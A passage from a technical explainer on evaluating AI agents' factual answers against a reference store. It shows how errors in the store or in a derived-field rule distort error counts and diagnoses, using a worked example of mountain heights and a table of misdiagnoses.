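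If we don't assume that the mistakes are unrelated, we know only that the agent's error rate lies within w of the observed disagreement, because each wrong entry can add at most one false flag or hide at most one error. In this example, the true rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 15.5%. If the corrected estimate is negative, the assumption is probably wrong or the audit overestimated w.

Reviewing only the 105 disagreements would correct the 10 wrongly counted against the agent but miss the 40 false matches, where the agent and the store share an error. The evaluator also has to check some of the 895 matches, and a random sample of 100 would contain four or five false ones on average. The check needs a source that doesn't copy from Wikipedia or Wikidata, such as a company's own filings for its headquarters or a national survey for a mountain's height.

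### What a wrong entry does to the diagnosis

In the three-mountain example, Denali is 6,190 metres high, Kilimanjaro 5,895 and Elbrus 5,642, so the gap between the highest and lowest is 548 metres. Suppose someone swapped two digits when building the store, so that it lists Elbrus at 5,462. The gap computed from the store is then 728 metres. In the table below, the agent always gives the right heights for the other two mountains.

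| Elbrus, as stated | Gap, as stated | Correct diagnosis | Diagnosis with the wrong entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,642 | 548 | No error | False fact, then a valid inference |
| 5,642 | 448 | Reasoning failure | False fact and reasoning failure |
| 5,462 | 728 | False fact, then a valid inference | No error |
| 5,462 | 548 | True answer that does not follow from the stated heights | Reasoning failure |

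If the store lists a wrong height, an agent that got everything right appears to have invented the height and then reasoned soundly from it. An agent that gives the same wrong height as the store gets a perfect score.

In every row, the evaluator still judges the subtraction correctly because it recomputes the gap from the agent's own heights. Wrong entries, like missing ones, mainly distort the count of false facts.

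Giving the agent the store's facts and rerunning the task can seem to confirm the mistake. An agent that reads a height of 5,462 in its prompt will probably change its gap from 548 to 728. Because 728 matches the value computed from the store, the evaluator would conclude that the agent had lacked the right height and that supplying it fixed the error.

The evaluator has reason to check the store if a tool log shows 5,642 on a reliable page, or if several agents give the same "false" value. Such agreement doesn't prove that the store is wrong. Li found that closely related models often give the same wrong answers about rare facts, so agreement is stronger evidence if the models come from different developers.

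An error in the rule for a derived field has the opposite effect. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow, two benchmarks in which models write database queries, and found widespread errors in the examples. A wrong reference query can produce a false answer from correct data. If the evaluator's rule for the gap subtracted Kilimanjaro's height instead of Elbrus's, the expected gap would be 295. Every agent that gave three correct heights and the correct gap of 548 would then appear to have reasoned incorrectly. To catch such mistakes, a second person can work out a few derived fields by hand before any agent runs.
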